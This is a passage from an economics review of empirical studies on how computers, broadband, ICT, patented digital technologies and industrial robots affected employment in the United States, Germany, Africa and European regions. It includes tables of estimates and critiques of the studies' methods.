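An occupation's routine task intensity is the natural log of its routine score minus the natural logs of its manual and abstract scores. A bookkeeper who scored 8 for routine tasks, 1 for manual tasks and 2 for abstract ones would have an intensity of 1.4, and a cleaner with scores of 3, 6 and 1 would have an intensity of −0.7. Autor and colleagues classed the third of jobs with the highest intensity in 1980 as routine. They measured an area's exposure to computers as the share of its jobs in those occupations at the start of each decade.

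An area's share of routine jobs could reflect recent local events as well as long-standing specialisation. The instrument therefore combines each area's industry mix in 1950 with each industry's share of routine jobs in other states. Firms in 1950 could not have been reacting to the cheap computers of the 1980s.

A clear drawback of the measure is that it picks up any change in routine work, whatever the cause. An assembler counts as exposed whether the job is lost to a computer, a robot or a plant abroad.

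### The mix of jobs and the number of jobs

Autor and colleagues compared 722 commuting zones over 1990–2000 and 2000–2007. For each extra percentage point in a zone's share of routine jobs, the share of working-age adults in routine occupations fell by 0.36 points over a decade. The share in managerial, professional and technical jobs rose by 0.15 points, and the share in manual and service jobs by 0.01 points, though neither rise is statistically significant. On these figures, other work replaced a little under half of the lost routine jobs. The employment-to-population ratio fell by about 0.2 points, which is not significant either.

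The same regression estimates the effect of competition from Chinese imports, measured in dollars of additional imports per worker. The table uses the published estimates to compare a heavily exposed area (75th percentile) with a lightly exposed one (25th percentile). The figures are changes in the employment-to-population ratio, in percentage points per decade.

| Group | Exposure to computers | Exposure to Chinese imports |
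|---|---|---|
| All adults aged 16–64 | −0.8 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| Men | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.8 |
| Women | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| No college education | −1.2 (not significant) | −1.3 |
| Some college education | −1.1 (weakly significant) | −0.6 |
| Under 40 | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| 40 and over | −1.5 (weakly significant) | −1.0 |

For all adults, the estimated effects of imports and computers on employment are almost the same size and differ mainly in precision. The 95% range is −1.4 to −0.4 points for imports and −2.6 to +1.0 for computers. The table therefore supports a more cautious conclusion than that of Autor and colleagues, who conclude that imports reduced employment while computers had a largely neutral effect.

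The estimate for computers also changes with the method. It shrinks to −0.2 points when the regression leaves out imports, and becomes a small gain when Autor and colleagues measure routine jobs separately in manufacturing and in other sectors. The evidence is compatible with no effect on total employment and with a loss as large as the one from Chinese imports.

The results for women show the clearest sign of a net job loss. In exposed areas, both sexes lost routine jobs at similar rates. Men made up for these losses with gains in managerial, professional and technical work, but women made no such gains. Most of the women who lost work left the labour force.

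Computers and imports also removed different kinds of work. Imports lowered employment in all the main groups of occupations. Only about half of the factory jobs lost to imports were on the production line, and most of the rest were managerial, professional, technical and clerical. A plant that loses its customers needs fewer people of every kind, but one that computerises its accounts still needs its engineers and drivers.

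The two kinds of exposure also occur in different places, which makes their effects easier to separate. Areas that competed with China made furniture, toys, clothes and shoes. Areas with many routine jobs included both factory districts around the Great Lakes and office cities such as New York, Chicago and Dallas.

The effect of computers moved from factories to offices. In manufacturing, areas exposed to computers lost production jobs in the 1980s and 1990s but not after 2000. Outside manufacturing, the loss of routine jobs grew each decade. For each extra percentage point of routine jobs in those sectors, the loss was 0.08 percentage points in the 1980s, 0.18 in the 1990s and 0.28 per decade in 2000–2007.

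In the 1980s, growth in managerial, professional and technical jobs outside manufacturing was more than three times the loss of routine jobs. By 2000–2007, the estimated gains in all other occupations offset little more than half of the loss of routine jobs and were no longer statistically significant. Results for the whole period may therefore look better than those for its last years.

Like the local estimates for robots, these are all relative effects, not national totals.

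### Broadband in the United States

Broadband providers build first where they expect the most customers, in dense and prosperous places. A simple comparison will therefore count growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of broadband. Two studies of the United States deal with this problem in different ways, using the same reports to the Federal Communications Commission (the national regulator) of how many providers had at least one subscriber in each ZIP code (postal area).

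Kolko (2010), in *Broadband and Local Growth*, measured broadband availability by the number of providers. Between 1999 and 2006, employment grew by about 6 percentage points more in areas that went from no provider to between one and three than in areas with no change. The relationship was strongest in industries that rely on information technology. In finance, information and professional services, the same change in broadband was associated with at least 12 points more growth. The relationship was also stronger in thinly populated areas.

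Two checks suggest that broadband was not simply following growth. Providers' expansion before 1999 was not linked to job growth after 1999, so providers do not seem to have anticipated that growth. Allowing for population growth reduced the estimate by only about a fifth.

Kolko also used the slope of the terrain as an instrument to predict where broadband would spread, because cables are more expensive to lay on steep ground. This raised the estimated gain to 64 percentage points, ten times the original figure, which Kolko considers implausible. Weighting every area equally, regardless of size, reduced the gain to about zero. Estimates that vary this much do little to show whether broadband caused the growth. In the abstract of the published article, *Broadband and local growth* (2012), Kolko says only that the evidence leans towards a causal effect.

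Even if broadband did bring jobs, residents may have gained little. Where it expanded, the population grew along with employment, and neither the employment rate nor average pay changed significantly. Median household income fell. Kolko attributes this to people moving or commuting to the new jobs. Japanese areas with more robots also had more jobs and more people, with a flat employment ratio.

Two of Kolko's other results are more favourable to residents. In the 1990s, when few places had broadband, its expansion was associated with higher employment rates, pay and incomes. And in a survey that re-interviewed some households over several years, people who had stayed in the same area were more likely to work for an employer as the number of broadband providers rose. Long-standing residents may therefore have done better than newcomers. Broadband had no effect on telecommuting, so working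 from home would not explain this.

Atasoy (2012), in *Essays on the Economics of Technology*, finds a clearer benefit for residents. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised a county's employment rate by 1.8 percentage points. Coverage is the share of the county's population living in a ZIP code with at least one internet provider. The study compares each of 3,116 counties with itself from 1999 to 2007, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as location.

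The size of the gain here also depends a good deal on the method. It was 3.3 points in a simple comparison of counties, 2.5 when Atasoy compared each county with itself over time, and 1.8 after allowing for changes common to all counties in a given year.

Atasoy attributes about 30% of the additional jobs to growth in the working-age population, another 40% to people joining the labour force and about 11% to a fall in unemployment, leaving roughly a fifth unexplained. The working-age population rose by only 0.4%, while employment rose by 2.3%. Most of the job growth came from existing workplaces taking on more staff, not from new ones opening.

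The gain was larger in rural counties, at 2.2 points. It also rose with education, from 1.5 points in a county where 17% of people had a degree to 3.0 points in a county at the 75th percentile for education. Atasoy takes this as evidence that broadband raises demand for skilled workers in particular.

The two studies' results may differ because they measure different events. Atasoy's measure changes when a place gets its first provider, while Kolko's also rises as more providers enter a market that already has some. But if first connections raised employment among residents, Kolko should have found a gain in the counties with the fewest providers in 1999, where the employment rate either fell slightly or did not change.

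Neither design is conclusive. Comparing a county with itself over time does not help if the county began to boom just before providers arrived. Atasoy finds that past broadband predicts employment but past employment does not predict broadband, which makes such an early boom a less likely explanation. Providers may still have responded to good local prospects that the employment figures did not yet reflect.

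### Unemployment and job search in Germany

In Germany, distance from the local telephone distribution point is a better instrument for broadband access. Most German broadband in the 2000s was DSL, which runs over the telephone wires between each home and that point. Beyond about five kilometres the wires cannot carry a fast signal, so connecting more distant villages meant digging up the ground to lay fibre. Engineers had chosen the sites of the distribution points before DSL existed, for telephone calls, whose quality did not depend on distance.

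*Broadband Infrastructure and Unemployment* (Czernich, 2011) used this distance to predict coverage in about 6,900 municipalities that had no distribution point of their own. Each additional kilometre lowered the share of households that could get DSL by about seven percentage points.

In an ordinary regression with controls, municipalities with ten percentage points more broadband coverage in 2006 had an unemployment rate 0.03 points lower. In the instrumental-variable regression, the relationship disappeared, both for all adults and for people under 25, who use the internet most. The published article, *Does broadband internet reduce the unemployment rate?* (2014), reaches the same conclusion.

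The German result is precise enough to rule out a large fall in unemployment. In the version with the most controls, going from no coverage to full coverage would change the unemployment rate by between −0.3 and +0.9 percentage points. This range is consistent with Atasoy's estimate of a 4.6% fall in the number of unemployed people, which would lower a 5% unemployment rate by only about 0.2 points.

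Unemployment is also a poor guide to the number of jobs. If a village gains 20 jobs and they all go to people who move in or who were not looking for work, employment rises but the number of unemployed people stays the same. The municipalities had only about 1,400 inhabitants on average, so many of the jobs that residents found or lost must have been elsewhere. Czernich's study therefore shows that broadband did little for the local unemployed, but not whether it created jobs.

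Later research that follows individuals is more positive about the internet's effect on job search. *Do Digital Information Technologies Help Unemployed Job Seekers Find a Job?* combines local broadband coverage with German employment records and uses technical obstacles to the network's expansion to isolate the effect of broadband. Unemployed people in areas with fast internet were more likely to find work after the first few months of unemployment. In survey data, those with internet access searched online more and had more job interviews after a few months, which may explain the result.

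In the United States, the cable company Comcast offered cheaper broadband to low-income families. Zuo, in *Employment Effects of Subsidized Broadband Internet for Low-Income Americans*, compared eligible with ineligible people, before and after the offer began, in places with more and less Comcast coverage. Where the offer was available, eligible people became more likely to have a job and earned more. More of them joined the labour force, and fewer were unemployed.

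Faster job search for one group does not necessarily raise total employment, because broadband may help one applicant get a job that another would have had. This is a particular problem for Zuo's design, which uses ineligible people as the comparison group. If eligible workers took jobs from ineligible ones, each job would enter the estimate twice, as a gain for the eligible group and a loss for the ineligible group. Total employment rises only if vacancies fill sooner or if employers create jobs because staff are easier to find.

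### Submarine cables in Africa

The most favourable results come from Africa, where fast internet arrived through submarine cables from other continents. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, used three datasets covering 12 countries to compare changes in employment between places that gained fast internet and places that did not. Employment rates rose substantially in the connected places, including among less educated workers.

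Kolko's study left open whether jobs had moved from one place to another, but Hjort and Poulsen find little or no sign of this. Average incomes also rose, unlike household incomes in Kolko's American counties. For the countries with data on firms, Hjort and Poulsen attribute part of the job growth to new firms, higher productivity and more exports. Some of the export jobs may have come at the expense of workers abroad.

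Broadband's effects in Africa are a poor guide to its effects in rich countries. A cable that brings a region its first fast connection lets firms reach markets they could not easily reach before. Broadband probably changed less in American and German towns, where firms already had good roads, telephones and slower internet.

### Jobs around technology firms

Technology can also raise local employment where firms produce it. Well-paid programmers eat out, get haircuts and see doctors, and their spending supports other jobs. Economists call the number of other jobs that follow from one new job the local multiplier. *ICT Investments and Labour Demand in OECD Countries* (Spiezia, 2018) reports an estimate by the economist Enrico Moretti that each new job in American software, technology or life sciences leads to five others in the local economy. Two are in skilled occupations, such as law and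 medicine, and three are in less skilled ones, such as waiting tables and working in shops.

If a software company opens in a city and hires 100 people, this multiplier implies another 200 skilled jobs and 300 less-skilled ones, for a total of 600. The national effect depends on where the company and the workers came from, and on what the software does. The table shows four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Jobs in the city | Jobs elsewhere | National total |
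|---|---|---|---|
| The company is new, and everyone hired was out of work | +600 | 0 | +600 |
| The company is new, but 400 people left jobs elsewhere that nobody refilled | +600 | −400 | +200 |
| The company moved from a city with the same multiplier | +600 | −600 | 0 |
| The company is new, but its software replaces 700 clerks in other cities | +600 | −700 | −100 |

A study of the city alone would find a gain of 600 jobs in all four cases. The second and third cases illustrate the usual objection to local multipliers, that the jobs may only have moved. The fourth is a more serious problem for estimating net employment, because a multiplier measures the effect on jobs near the people who make a technology and leaves out the people whose work the technology replaces, who mostly live elsewhere.

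A study of American cities in the 1990s by Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa, cited by Spiezia, also supports the idea that high earners create local service jobs. Employment in services that replace housework grew faster in cities where the highest-paid workers' share of the wage bill rose. Spending by high earners could explain about a third of the growth in these jobs among workers without a college education.

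The size of the multiplier is much less certain. Spiezia also reports an estimate of only 0.5 additional jobs for each new job in the mobile app industry, a tenth of Moretti's estimate of five. The two estimates cover different industries, but the gap is a reason not to apply Moretti's to technology jobs in general. His estimate also includes life sciences, so it does not measure ICT alone.

### Why the estimates are more favourable than those for robots

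Part of the difference between robots and ICT is probably real. A welding robot takes over welding, whereas a computer can replace a filing clerk and also make an architect more productive. In their review, Hötte and colleagues find that ICT mostly helped highly skilled workers, people in non-routine jobs and those in services. They note that robot studies do not examine whether robots make workers better at the tasks they keep. Spiezia points out that ICT also includes new products, such as smartphones and e-books, as well as new ways of making existing ones. Industrial robots mainly change how factories make things.

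This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that American areas with more exposure to IT capital did no worse in employment than others. But some of the contrast with robots comes from what researchers measure. Robot exposure counts machines that firms install to do production work, while an estimate of broadband's effect combines uses that replace workers, such as automating an office, with uses that help them, such as finding customers or a job.

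ICT also spread more evenly than robots, so any job losses it caused are harder to detect by comparing local areas. By 2005, about 91% of American ZIP codes had broadband. If online shopping has since closed shops in every county, a comparison between counties will miss most of the lost jobs. Atasoy found that broadband was already reducing employment in the industries with the least skilled workers before 2008, while coverage still varied.

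Studies of computers and the internet also use weaker methods, on average, than studies of robots. The American job losses from robots remain when researchers use an instrument, at least for the years before 2007. In Germany, the apparent benefit of broadband for the unemployed disappeared when Czernich used one. Atasoy's estimate fell by nearly half as the comparisons became stricter, and Kolko's instrument produced no usable estimate. Broadband tends to go to places that are already doing well, while American robots were concentrated in car-making towns that had other problems. These patterns would make ICT look better for jobs than robots even if their true effects were the same.

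## Robots and ICT together in the regions of Europe

Several studies compare regions across many European countries, and some estimate the effects of robots and ICT in the same regions and years. The results for robots differ. Two comparisons find that robots reduced employment in at least some countries, while the study with the most complete regional data finds that job losses in factories and gains in services roughly cancel out. Studies of digital technology as a whole find net gains, but these either depend on where business owners spend their profits or are estimated from the technology firms could use rather than what they do use.

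### Displacement, sales and local spending

Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, studied technology that replaces routine work in 238 regions of 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. Like Autor and colleagues in the United States, they looked at the share of workers in routine jobs rather than counting machines. These workers, here clerks, machine operators and assemblers, made up 22% of the workforce in the average region, ranging from 13% to 34%.

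Total employment grew about as fast in regions that started with many routine jobs as in other regions, but the type of work changed. For each extra percentage point in a region's initial share of routine jobs, employment in industries that sell to other regions, such as manufacturing, transport and finance, grew by 0.12% to 0.24% less a year (the smaller figure is not statistically significant). Employment in local services, such as shops, restaurants and schools, grew by 0.18% to 0.27% more a year.

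Gregory and colleagues built a model to explain this pattern and to add up the effects for Europe as a whole. As machines for routine tasks become cheaper, firms that sell to other regions use them in place of workers. Lower costs then let these firms cut their prices, sell more and hire. The extra sales also raise incomes in the region, and residents spend some of that money on local services, which in the model use only labour. At given wages, the total is

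change in demand for labour = jobs displaced × (−1 + σ + σ × N/T)

where σ is the percentage rise in sales when a region's products become 1% cheaper, N is the number of jobs in local services, and T is the number in industries that sell to other regions. The preferred estimate of σ is 1.5. If N and T are equal and machines displace 100 workers, the model gives these results:

| Step | Owners spend all profits in the region | Owners spend no profits in Europe |
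|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers | −100 | −100 |
| Firms sell more | +150 | +150 |
| Residents spend more on local services | +150 | +50 |
| Total | +200 | +100 |

The second column assumes that routine and other workers earn the same. It fits the 2019 paper's finding that labour demand rises only half as much if people spend only their wages locally. Gregory and colleagues consider that case too restrictive, since some profits surely stay in Europe, but they had no data on where profits go.

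These totals also overstate how many people would find work, because wages rise when firms want more workers, and some firms then hire fewer people than they had planned. If a 1% rise in wages drew 0.5% more people into work, the gain of 200 in the first column would shrink to about 64 jobs in the model.

The larger problem is σ, which measures how readily buyers switch from one region's products to another's. Part of what a region gains by cutting its prices therefore comes from its competitors. If every region cuts prices together, those gains largely cancel out, and the 2019 formula does not account for this. With a σ of 1, higher sales would only just replace the 100 lost jobs, and the total would range from zero if owners spent none of their profits locally to a gain of 100 if they spent all of them there. The published version, *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons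 and Zierahn-Weilage, 2021), focuses on trade between regions and still finds net employment growth. It also concludes that the number of jobs created depends on who receives the gains.

The model uses the slower growth of routine jobs, which lagged behind other jobs by 2.8% a year, as an indirect measure of technological change. Like the American measure of routine jobs, this measure cannot separate the effects of machines from those of offshoring.

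### Robots in six countries and in nine

In a 2018 working paper for Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, Francesco Chiacchio, Georgios Petropoulos and David Pichler applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to regions in six EU countries. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the local estimate for the United States. Their estimates for information technology were positive.

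A pooled estimate like this can hide differences between countries. *Automation and Adjustment in Europe* (Chen and Frey, 2021), a report for the EU-funded Technequality project, presents a separate regression for each of nine countries, using robot adoption in other European countries as the instrument. Most of the data cover the early 1990s to 2007. The table shows how one more robot per thousand workers changed the employment-to-population ratio, in percentage points. Estimates without a note are not statistically significant.

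| Country | Total | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +1.06 | −0.24 | +1.29 |
| Finland | +0.07 | −0.29 | +0.45 |
| France | −0.30 | −0.36 | +0.05 |
| Germany | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 (significant) |
| Italy | −0.42 (significant) | −0.21 (significant) | −0.21 (weakly significant) |
| Norway | −3.22 (weakly significant) | −0.84 | −2.33 (weakly significant) |
| Spain | +0.03 | −0.16 (significant) | +0.18 (weakly significant) |
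| Sweden | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| United Kingdom | −0.94 (weakly significant) | −0.60 (significant) | −0.31 |

The estimates for manufacturing are all negative, though only three are clearly different from zero. For total employment, the German and Spanish estimates are not significant, but they are precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the American one. The estimates for Denmark, Finland, France and Sweden are also not significant, and they are too imprecise to rule out such a loss. The French estimate comes from only 19 regions.

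The Norwegian figure is far too large to be an effect of robots alone. Norway and the United Kingdom installed only about 0.3 robots per thousand workers in the average area, against 2.2 in Italy. The average Norwegian area therefore lost about one percentage point of employment, roughly the same as the average Italian one. This loss is only relative to less exposed areas. The employment ratio rose by 10.4 points in the most exposed quarter of Norwegian areas and by 12.8 points in the least exposed.

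Chen and Frey suggest that the job losses per robot were large because the first robots in a country raise productivity most. But a larger productivity effect should create more jobs and so make the losses smaller, as they partly concede. A more likely reason is that when areas differ by only a fraction of a robot per thousand workers, job losses from any other trouble in their factories look like a huge effect per robot. When Chen and Frey separate out the car industry, each additional robot per thousand workers in other industries appears to lower the employment ratio by 13 percentage points in Norway and 16 in the United Kingdom, or well over 100 jobs per robot.

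The size of the Italian loss is more credible, but the finding conflicts with Dottori's study, which found no clear effect on total employment up to 2016. Chen and Frey note that Dottori's estimates for the years up to 2001 are close to theirs. They also find no sign of the gain in German services that Dauth and colleagues reported for 1994–2014, and suggest that robots may have created more jobs after the Great Recession. If so, studies that end in 2007 would find a worse effect on jobs than studies that cover later years.

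### Robots, hardware and software in 270 regions

Jestl's *Industrial Robots, and Information and Communication Technology* (2022) extends the period studied to 2016 and puts robots and ICT in the same regression. It covers 270 regions in 23 countries, including the United Kingdom. It also addresses a problem with the earlier regional studies, the lack of a single reliable count of jobs by industry in each European region.

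Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes business statistics for detailed industries, but the data have gaps and the definitions change over time. Regional accounts are consistent but group many industries together, while national accounts cover detailed industries but don't break them down by region. Jestl filled the gaps in the business statistics and then rescaled them repeatedly until their totals matched both sets of accounts. Chiacchio and colleagues used the business statistics without these corrections. Another multi-country study that found job losses, by Anton and colleagues in 2020, relied mainly on a labour force survey, which Jestl considers poorly suited to measuring regional industries.

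Jestl divided ICT into computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, and software and databases. Exposure to each is the growth in its capital stock per worker that a region's 1995 industry mix predicts. The regressions compare regions within the same country and control for the workforce, the share of manufacturing and trade with China. These are the effects on the employment rate from 2001 to 2016, in percentage points:

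| Increase in exposure | Total | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more robot per thousand workers | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.13 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| €1,000 more hardware per worker | −0.24 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.24 (not significant) |
| €1,000 more telecommunications equipment per worker | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.16 (not significant) |
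| €1,000 more software and databases per worker | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The factory loss is about two jobs per robot, close to the German and American figures. For total employment, the 95% range is from a fall of 0.19 points to a rise of 0.19 points. This range excludes the American local loss of 0.39 points but includes the lower end of Chiacchio and colleagues' estimates of the loss. The true range may be wider, because Jestl did not correct for industry shocks that distant regions share.

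Robots reduced employment most clearly in vehicles, electronics, and chemicals and plastics. They raised it in shops, transport and hotels, and in professional and administrative services. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found nearly all of the gain in business services. The wider European pattern could mean that households also had more to spend, although transport firms may just have moved more goods for the factories.

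The gain outside manufacturing is less certain than the loss within it. When Jestl measures growth in the number of jobs, using robot adoption in the United States as the instrument, the gain is 0.3% for each additional robot per thousand workers and only weakly significant. With South Korean adoption as the instrument, the gain is clearly significant but three times as large. Both instruments are meant to isolate the same effect, so the evidence supports some gain in services but gives little indication of its size.

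Jestl's results for robots hold when Germany or outlying regions are excluded and when larger regions are given more weight. They are also similar for 2001–2008 and 2008–2016. This similarity is evidence against the idea that robots became better for jobs after the recession, and it contrasts with the American studies, in which losses stopped after about 2010. The disagreement with Chiacchio and colleagues is therefore probably due more to the data or the choice of countries than to the years studied.

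Software is the only technology in the study that appears to have lowered total employment, measured as a share of the working-age population. Regions with more exposure to software had about the same job growth as others, but their working-age population grew faster, so their employment rate fell relative to other regions. Software spending was especially high in Ireland and Sweden and in parts of France and Spain. Many of the regions that attract software firms also attract students and migrants. The software result stops being significant when Jestl gives larger regions more weight, except in some individual industries.

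The results for hardware were more favourable. Each additional €1,000 of hardware per worker was associated with 1.7% more manufacturing jobs, but not with a higher share of people working in manufacturing. The job growth may have led to the investment, since growing factories buy computers. Jestl had no good instrument to separate cause from effect, because American and Japanese investment predicted European ICT investment poorly. All the ICT estimates therefore come from ordinary regressions.

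The data on ICT are also much weaker than those on robots. Jestl had to estimate detailed ICT spending for nine countries from similar economies. The figures for Ireland, which had some of the largest increases, are based on British and Dutch patterns. Outside manufacturing, where most ICT is, the regional job counts use only broad sectors, so a wholesale warehouse and a corner shop count as the same industry. These errors could hide real job gains or losses from ICT.

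A single average can also hide changes in a technology's effect on jobs as it matures. Firms that buy an early version may need extra engineers to make it work, while later buyers can use it to replace staff straight away. Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit (2022) studied how the link between automation investment and employment in European manufacturing varied over time, by technology and by industry. They asked how employment adjusts in places as different as Inner London with its service firms, Stuttgart with its advanced factories, and Calabria with its dependence on tourism.

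### Forty technologies at once

Measures of robots, hardware and software leave out much of the technology firms have bought since 2010. In *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024) used patents to cover a wider range of technologies. They started with about 190,000 inventions from 2012 to 2021 and used a language model to turn each patent title into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for titles with similar meanings. They then grouped similar patents into 40 technologies, including 3D printing, machine learning, mobile payments and industrial robots.

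They then compared the patents with official descriptions of industries. A patent for choosing television adverts from viewers' online profiles, for example, closely matches the description of the advertising industry. Each industry's exposure to a technology is the sum of these matches, with more weight on frequently cited patents. A region's exposure is the average for its sectors across all 40 technologies, weighted by each sector's share of regional jobs in 2010.

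In 320 regions of 32 countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the employment-to-population ratio by 0.91 percentage points, or about 1.8%, between 2012 and 2019. Employment of university graduates rose by 0.70 points, while employment of people with mid-level education fell by 0.30 points. People with the least education gained 0.53 points, though this gain is only weakly significant. Women gained about twice as much as men.

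The instrument is the same measure without European patents. Only 7% of the patents are European, so the two versions are almost identical and the instrument removes very little. The estimate is causal only if regions with different industries would otherwise have had similar job growth. That is doubtful, because the most exposed regions were mainly capital cities with large service sectors, which may have recovered faster from the financial crisis for other reasons. However, exposure after 2012 was not associated with changes in total employment between 2002 and 2009, which is reassuring.

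The results by sector fit poorly with the total. Prytkova and colleagues report that gains in information and communication, property, professional and administrative services, and other services such as entertainment more than offset losses in agriculture, industry, finance and public services. But the ten sector estimates add up to a loss of about 0.5 points, while the overall estimate is a gain of 0.9. The two need not match exactly, because each sector's regression controls for that sector's initial size. Still, a gap this large suggests that the overall gain depends on how the regression accounts for regions' existing industries.

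### Why one technology alone can give a different sign

Prytkova and colleagues also estimated the effect of each technology while holding exposure to the others constant. Industrial robots, machine learning and mobile payments reduced total employment, and 3D printing, remote monitoring and e-learning increased it. They therefore argue that studies of robots or AI alone understate the benefits of digital technology as a whole.

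Two separate issues are involved. One is simply that a single technology may destroy jobs even if the full set creates them. The other is a bias that arises when firms adopt technologies together and the regression includes only one of them:

estimated effect of A = true effect of A + (effect of B × extra B that comes with each unit of A)

Suppose each unit of exposure to machine learning lowers the employment ratio by 0.3 points, while each unit of exposure to e-learning raises it by 1 point. If regions with one more unit of machine learning also have half a unit more e-learning, a study of machine learning alone would find a gain of 0.2 points (−0.3 + 0.5). If regions with more machine learning instead have less e-learning, the study would overstate the loss from machine learning.

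The bias can therefore be upward or downward. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023) studied AI on its own in European regions between 2011 and 2018 and found that regions with more jobs exposed to AI had better employment growth. Prytkova and colleagues found the opposite for machine learning once they held other technologies constant. The two studies measure exposure differently, but their results may also differ because regions with many AI-exposed office jobs probably use many other digital tools.

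Leaving out ICT seems to have little effect on the estimates for robots. When Jestl added the three kinds of ICT to the regression, the estimated effect of robots on the total employment rate moved from −0.02 to 0.00 points. Adding ICT to the American and German robot studies also made little difference to their conclusions. Differences in technologies, years and methods therefore explain most of the contrast between job losses from robots and job gains from digital technology, and studying robots alone explains only a small part.

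### What patents leave out

A patent shows that someone invented a technology, not that a firm in Europe uses it. Prytkova and colleagues describe their measure as potential adoption. The measure gives each sector the same exposure in every country, so banks in Bulgaria and Sweden count as equally exposed. The regional comparison also uses only ten broad sectors, so a region of car plants and a region of bakeries have the same exposure if manufacturing employs the same share of people in both. Every earlier regional study of robots drew its evidence mainly from such differences between manufacturing industries.

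Timing is another difficulty. Firms take years to turn many inventions into products, so a patent from 2018 can hardly have changed employment by 2019. The sample also starts in 2012, so it leaves out older technology such as ordinary accounting software, even though firms that installed it in those years may have cut clerical jobs. Nor do patents cover technology that its makers keep secret or release freely, as they do with much software.

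The text comparison cannot fully separate firms that make a technology from firms that use it. Information and communication is among the most exposed sectors partly because its firms develop digital products. As with local multipliers, hiring by software firms can therefore raise employment in exposed regions even if the software replaces workers elsewhere.

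## Industries compared across countries

Regional studies have to use each region's mix of industries to estimate how many robots it received. Studies that compare industries across countries don't need this estimate, because the IFR counts robots by industry within each country. Their findings still disagree. The best-known study finds higher productivity and no significant fall in employment across 17 countries, but much of its evidence comes from comparing factories with farms, schools and building sites. A 2026 study finds that robots can be associated with either more or fewer jobs, depending on how much the industry also invests in ICT. Neither study measures the net effect on employment, because both leave out most of the jobs that robots create or destroy outside the industry that uses them.

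### What the comparison leaves out

Each observation is one industry in one country, such as food processing in Portugal. The usual regression is

change in employment = country effect + industry effect + β × change in robots

The country effect removes anything that affected all of a country's industries, such as a recession. The industry effect removes anything that affected an industry in every country, such as a worldwide fall in demand for newsprint. The coefficient β then measures whether, for example, car-making did better in the countries whose carmakers added more robots, relative to other industries in the same countries.

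This creates the same problem as the comparison of Easton and Weston, with industries in place of towns. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 car workers and 1,000 food workers. In one country, carmakers install robots and cut 100 jobs. Cars become cheaper, and households spend the savings on food, which creates 100 jobs. Total employment is unchanged in both countries. But employment has fallen by 10% in car-making and risen by 10% in food, so the regression shows a loss of 20%, twice the true loss in car-making. If the 100 new jobs are in restaurants and the data do not cover restaurants, the regression shows a loss of 10% and no gain.

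The second case is common because the IFR has little information on services, so most of these studies leave out shops, hotels, banks and business services. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that most of the job losses in the United States were outside manufacturing. In Germany, nearly all the gains were in business services. Researchers can trace some of these jobs with input-output tables, but not with a regression on industries.

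### Productivity and employment in 17 countries

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied data from 1993 to 2007 for 17 countries, including Australia, South Korea, the United States and much of Europe. The data covered 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing, according to *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, their summary of an earlier version of the paper.

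Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, the value produced per hour of work, and lowered the prices of what the industries sold. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

Graetz and Michaels's first instrument was the share of an industry's hours worked in replaceable occupations. Using data on American workers in 1980, they classed an occupation as replaceable if its title matched one of the uses the IFR lists for robots, such as welding. This share predicts how many robots the industry later bought. Their second instrument was the share of tasks that involve reaching and handling.

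Both instruments have one value per industry, the same in every country. A regression that uses them cannot include industry effects, because those would absorb all the variation in the instruments. It therefore compares different industries, such as car-making and farming, rather than the same industry in different countries.

### Factories compared with farms and schools

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran the analysis using Graetz and Michaels's code. Between 1993 and 2007, manufacturing and mining added an average of 1.8 robots per million hours worked, while farming, construction, utilities, and education and research added 0.03. These two groups differ in many other ways. Factories compete on price with producers worldwide, while schools serve their own country and governments regulate utilities. The instrument cannot separate the effects of such differences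 from the effect of robots.

Graetz and Michaels also replaced the number of robots added with each industry's rank, which gives tiny differences a lot of weight. Their regression treats the gap between the 5th percentile and the median as equal to the gap between the median and the 95th percentile. Bekhtiar and colleagues calculated in an earlier version of their paper that the first gap was only 0.087 robots added per million hours, while the second was 7.8, almost 90 times as large.

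The table uses the revised paper's estimates to show how total hours worked change when an industry moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile of robot adoption.

| Method | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument, with controls close to the original ones | −21% (not significant) | +43% |
| Instrument, with added controls for trade and workers' ages | −29% | +36% (not significant) |
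| Industry effects and the added controls, but no instrument | −1% (not significant) | +3% (not significant) |

The first estimate, −21%, is closest to Graetz and Michaels's finding of no significant effect. Its 95% range runs from −42% to +8%, so it is weak evidence that robots left employment unchanged.

The sign of the estimate depends on which industries are in the sample. Robots appear to cut hours when all 14 industries are included, but to increase them by an implausible amount when the sample is limited to industries that use robots. One likely reason, as in the American local comparison, is that textile firms added few robots but were losing work for other reasons.

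The last row comes closest to a like-for-like comparison because it compares the same industry in countries where it added more robots and countries where it added fewer. The estimated effect of adding more robots is close to zero in both samples. For manufacturing and mining, the 95% range is −3% to +9%, which excludes a large loss of hours within these industries. However, these estimates don't use an instrument, so they could miss a loss if growing industries bought more robots.

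Bekhtiar and colleagues also find that robots raised productivity, but by less than Graetz and Michaels estimated. They first reported that Graetz and Michaels's results "collapse" when the sample contains only industries with many robots. In the revised version of their paper, the estimated effect on labour productivity falls by about half but remains significant once they control for workers' ages. They calculate that productivity across the whole economy would have been 3.5% lower in 2007 without the robots added since 1993, compared with Graetz and Michaels's figure of 5.1%.

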